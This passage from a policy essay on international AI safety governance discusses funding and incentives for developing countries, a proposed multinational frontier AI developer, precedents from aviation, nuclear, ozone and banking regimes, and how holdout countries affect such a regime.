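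Some of these countries have more to bargain with than E does. South-East Asia is attracting investment in data centres, which puts several governments there in B's position. The Jakarta Post's *Southeast Asia must assert its agency in AI, forum says* (2026) quotes Elina Noor of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who told a forum in November that the leverage she favours is "the ability to say no". A government that can refuse land and electricity can ask for something in return for providing them, as long as its neighbour does not accept the same data centre on easier terms.

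The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asks for a real part in setting standards and safety tests, finance for computing, compulsory technology transfer, and "interoperability, not uniformity" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It also wants open-source AI, so that countries can adapt models to their own languages and avoid depending on one supplier. Many supporters of a safety regime want the power to stop a company from publishing a dangerous model, which conflicts with this last demand. A country that relies on open models could therefore lose a good deal by joining such a regime.

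Unequal capacity explains much of this. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. All other countries, including Japan, Britain, India and the Gulf states, share the remaining 5 per cent. These shares are rough because the underlying data cover only known clusters of chips. About 2 per cent of AI research comes from Africa, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of a meeting of diplomats.

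Poorer countries also have few people who could test a model or respond to an attack. Kenya was the only African country among the Network's founding members, and no founding member came from Latin America or South Asia. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

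Representation varies between bodies. Nearly half the members of the UN's scientific panel come from developing regions. Roughly 40 of ISO's 170 or so national members vote on its joint AI committee. A vote is of little use to a standards office that cannot spare an engineer to read the drafts. The diplomats at the UN Foundation's meeting called technical standards a "hidden power" and worried about regulatory lock-in, in which a country builds its systems around one bloc's rules and later cannot afford to change.

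Founders could also lower the cost of joining instead of paying countries to bear it. Costa Rica has suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says this could consist of shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. If that cut E's cost from 5 to 2, aid worth 2 would be enough without any penalty.

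### What is on offer and what exists

In New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The target was $3 billion, which is less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the UN transcript. Divided equally among 130 developing countries, it would come to about $23 million each.

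Nine months later the fund still had no money. The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The hosts' closing declaration contains no firm funding commitments and names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Participants also proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* promises a much larger Africa AI Fund of $60 billion, drawing on public, private and philanthropic money. In the Global Network Initiative's summary of the July meeting in Geneva, participants called finance the largest and least discussed part of the divide between countries.

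Most existing efforts are cheaper. The UN supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, Chatham House reports. Malaysia set up an AI Safety Network for ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, while chairing it in 2025. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, wants the work to outlast the governments that began it and warned against standards that are only "strong on paper".

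The UN scientific panel's brief of November 2026 recommends sets of test questions that native speakers help to write, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Poorer countries could help produce these with little money. The panel also found that data has the highest reuse value of any investment in AI capacity but attracts the least money, Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports. By writing a good safety test in Kiswahili, Kenya would have something that A's regulator and companies need and cannot easily write themselves, and would gain a say in the evidence as well as the right to read it.

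Access to models is a weaker incentive than it looks. The founders could offer members cheap use of the best closed models, but D and E can already download open-weight models, many of them Chinese, for free. Membership would give them models that are only a few months more advanced.

On penalties, French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that market access should depend on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call, allAfrica reports, up from six countries and ten companies two weeks earlier. If enough large markets adopted this condition, it could influence a company in A, as the EU's market rules already do. It could also shut out a start-up in E that cannot pay for the required evaluations.

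### A joint developer for mid-sized economies

In November 2025, Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposed a more expensive answer to dependence. Their proposal is for countries that have good researchers, data and some computing power, but not enough to keep up with the United States and China on their own. Such a country can rent foreign models and accept that the supplier may cut it off, or use fewer of them and fall behind. Washington's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seven months later showed that the risk of being cut off was real.

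One proposal is for these countries to build frontier models together. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, as members of the physics laboratory CERN do, and could receive licences in proportion to their contributions. A few central sites would do most of the work, under managers who could act without every member's approval. The partnership would concentrate on reliability rather than try to match American spending. Hospitals and ministries want reliable models, and the largest companies have less reason to put reliability first.

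The costs rise quickly, even on the blueprint's own projections:

| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
| One leading computing cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method behind these figures is unreliable, and they cite a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that a training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. They value the EU's commitments to AI computing at more than €20 billion, roughly the price of one leading cluster in 2028. European universities and companies also expect to use the EU's machines.

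The blueprint's figures on talent are optimistic too. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China, but this includes anyone born elsewhere. An Indian researcher who has worked in California for twenty years counts, even though the partnership would still have to persuade her to leave.

Nobody has built the partnership, though some of the hardware exists, such as the German supercomputer Jupiter with its 24,000 GPUs. The partnership would end its members' dependence on American models, but the chips come mostly from American companies, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, so a US government that disliked the project could refuse to license them.

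The plan has one strong point as a way to get countries into a safety regime. Members could make guaranteed access to a good model conditional on accepting common tests and stop mechanisms, and no foreign government could withdraw that access by letter. But the plan would also add a competitor at the frontier, which could make everyone hurry. Abecassis and colleagues expect the opposite, because a responsible project would attract researchers and force rivals to improve. That may be true of recruitment, but it is less likely when a rival is about to release a better model. The plan also has little to offer E, which could at best become a research partner.

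### Four earlier bargains

Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has audited whether each member state has the laws, inspectors and licensing it needs to keep flying safe. The agency cannot ground aircraft, so the pressure to improve comes from the countries that airlines want to fly to. In January 2014 American regulators decided that India's safety oversight fell short, and Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until it improved, which took over a year.

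An audit of this kind would suit AI in one way, because E would learn what it lacked before anyone penalised it. The pressure works on airlines because an aircraft has to land somewhere. A company hosting a model also needs customers abroad, but whoever runs the copy in D does not. Safety rules for aircraft also rest on measurements. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, recalled in New Delhi how much testing it took to learn how far other planes should stay behind an A380, the largest airliner. AI testers have no comparably reliable way to measure whether a model will stop.

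**Nuclear technology.** Countries without nuclear weapons accept international inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in return they may receive help with peaceful uses such as power and medicine. Iraq was a member but ran a secret weapons programme until the Gulf War of 1991, partly at sites it had never declared. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India, which had not signed the treaty, from their export rules, so it could buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons.

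If A gave an important holdout full access to its models for the sake of an alliance, E would reasonably ask why it had paid to join. A supplier can later withhold fuel from a reactor, and a company can end access to a model it hosts, but it cannot take back parameters it has already handed over.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the closest precedent for the incentive model. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. China and India held back until members agreed in 1990 to pay poorer countries' extra costs of complying. The first three-year budget for this was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every member of the UN did.

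But the chemicals had substitutes, so people could still buy refrigerators, and a few companies made most of both the chemicals and the substitutes. With frontier AI, the ability that makes a model dangerous is often what makes it valuable. Scientists could also catch cheating by sampling the air, which wouldn't reveal a training run. In 2018 they found unexpected emissions of a banned gas this way, and they later traced much of them to eastern China. The nearest equivalent to the banned chemicals is the advanced chip, which also comes from very few factories, so trade measures would work better on chips than on models.

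Central bankers from a small group of rich countries set up the Basel Committee in 1974. Its standards on how much capital banks must hold are not legally binding, yet about a hundred countries outside the committee have adopted at least some of them. If a country ignores them, its banks may pay more to borrow and struggle to get licences abroad. The IMF and World Bank also check how the country supervises its banks.

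The Basel banking rules show how quickly rules can spread without a universal treaty, and why Wagner objects to receiving other people's standards. The Basel Committee wrote the rules for large international banks. Poorer countries with few supervisors spent scarce time on these rules, and some passed them without enforcing them. Brazil, China and India got seats on the committee only in 2009, after the rules had failed to prevent a financial crisis in the rich countries. The Network could spread AI standards just as quickly, but admit more members before it settles its tests.

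### How much one holdout matters

When a poor country without large data centres stays out, it weakens incident reporting and leaves its own people less safe, but it does not create a new source of danger. B would create one if it left, dropped all its rules and invited any company to train AI models there.

Some people think a single refuge like that would defeat the regime. The clearest example is Scher and colleagues, who fear that one superintelligence could be built outside their treaty. Companies and researchers could move to B, and members might leave the regime once they saw an outsider catching up. A refuge is also likely to appear. If thirty countries could host such training, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of allowing it, the chance that at least one would is about 79 per cent.

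Others reply that a refuge only limits how much time the regime gains. Suppose B has a tenth of the computing power that a frontier model needs today. If better methods keep cutting the computing power needed to a third each year, B would reach today's frontier in about 2.1 years, or about 1.3 years if it also doubled its chips every year. Members could keep the delay closer to two years by controlling chip sales.

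The regime would gain far less time if the holdout already had strong developers that published their models. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on what researchers measure. In 2025, Abecassis and colleagues used three months for some abilities and more than six for released models in general. Epoch AI reported a gap of about four months in May 2026, and Casper and Mindermann gave a range of three to twelve months that July.

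The gap might also change once a regime existed. Developers of open models learn from the leaders' published methods and sometimes from their models' answers, so they might slow down if the leaders did. But if the leaders' best researchers moved to the holdout, the gap could close or reverse.

Whether four months is enough depends on the danger. Suppose A's testers find in January that a new model can break into a common type of hospital software. They can tell the software's maker, which can fix the flaw and send hospitals the update before an open-weight model with the same ability appears in May. Against a danger like this, a regime with one large holdout is still well worth having. It would achieve much less against superintelligence, for which Scher and colleagues want decades. People often disagree about holdouts because they want the regime to address different dangers.

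The governments in Washington and Beijing could do the most damage by staying out, and they are also the hardest to move with aid or penalties. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either had promised to support the Bridgetown summit's appeal. E could not impose a trade penalty that either would notice. Aid to E would not change their minds, but it would determine whether E could use the extra time the regime provided. The roughly 25 low-income countries have six response teams among them, so most have nobody to receive the warning in January and make sure that hospitals install the repair. If a team cost $2 million a year, fifty new ones would cost $100 million a year, a thirtieth of what Guterres wants for the fund.
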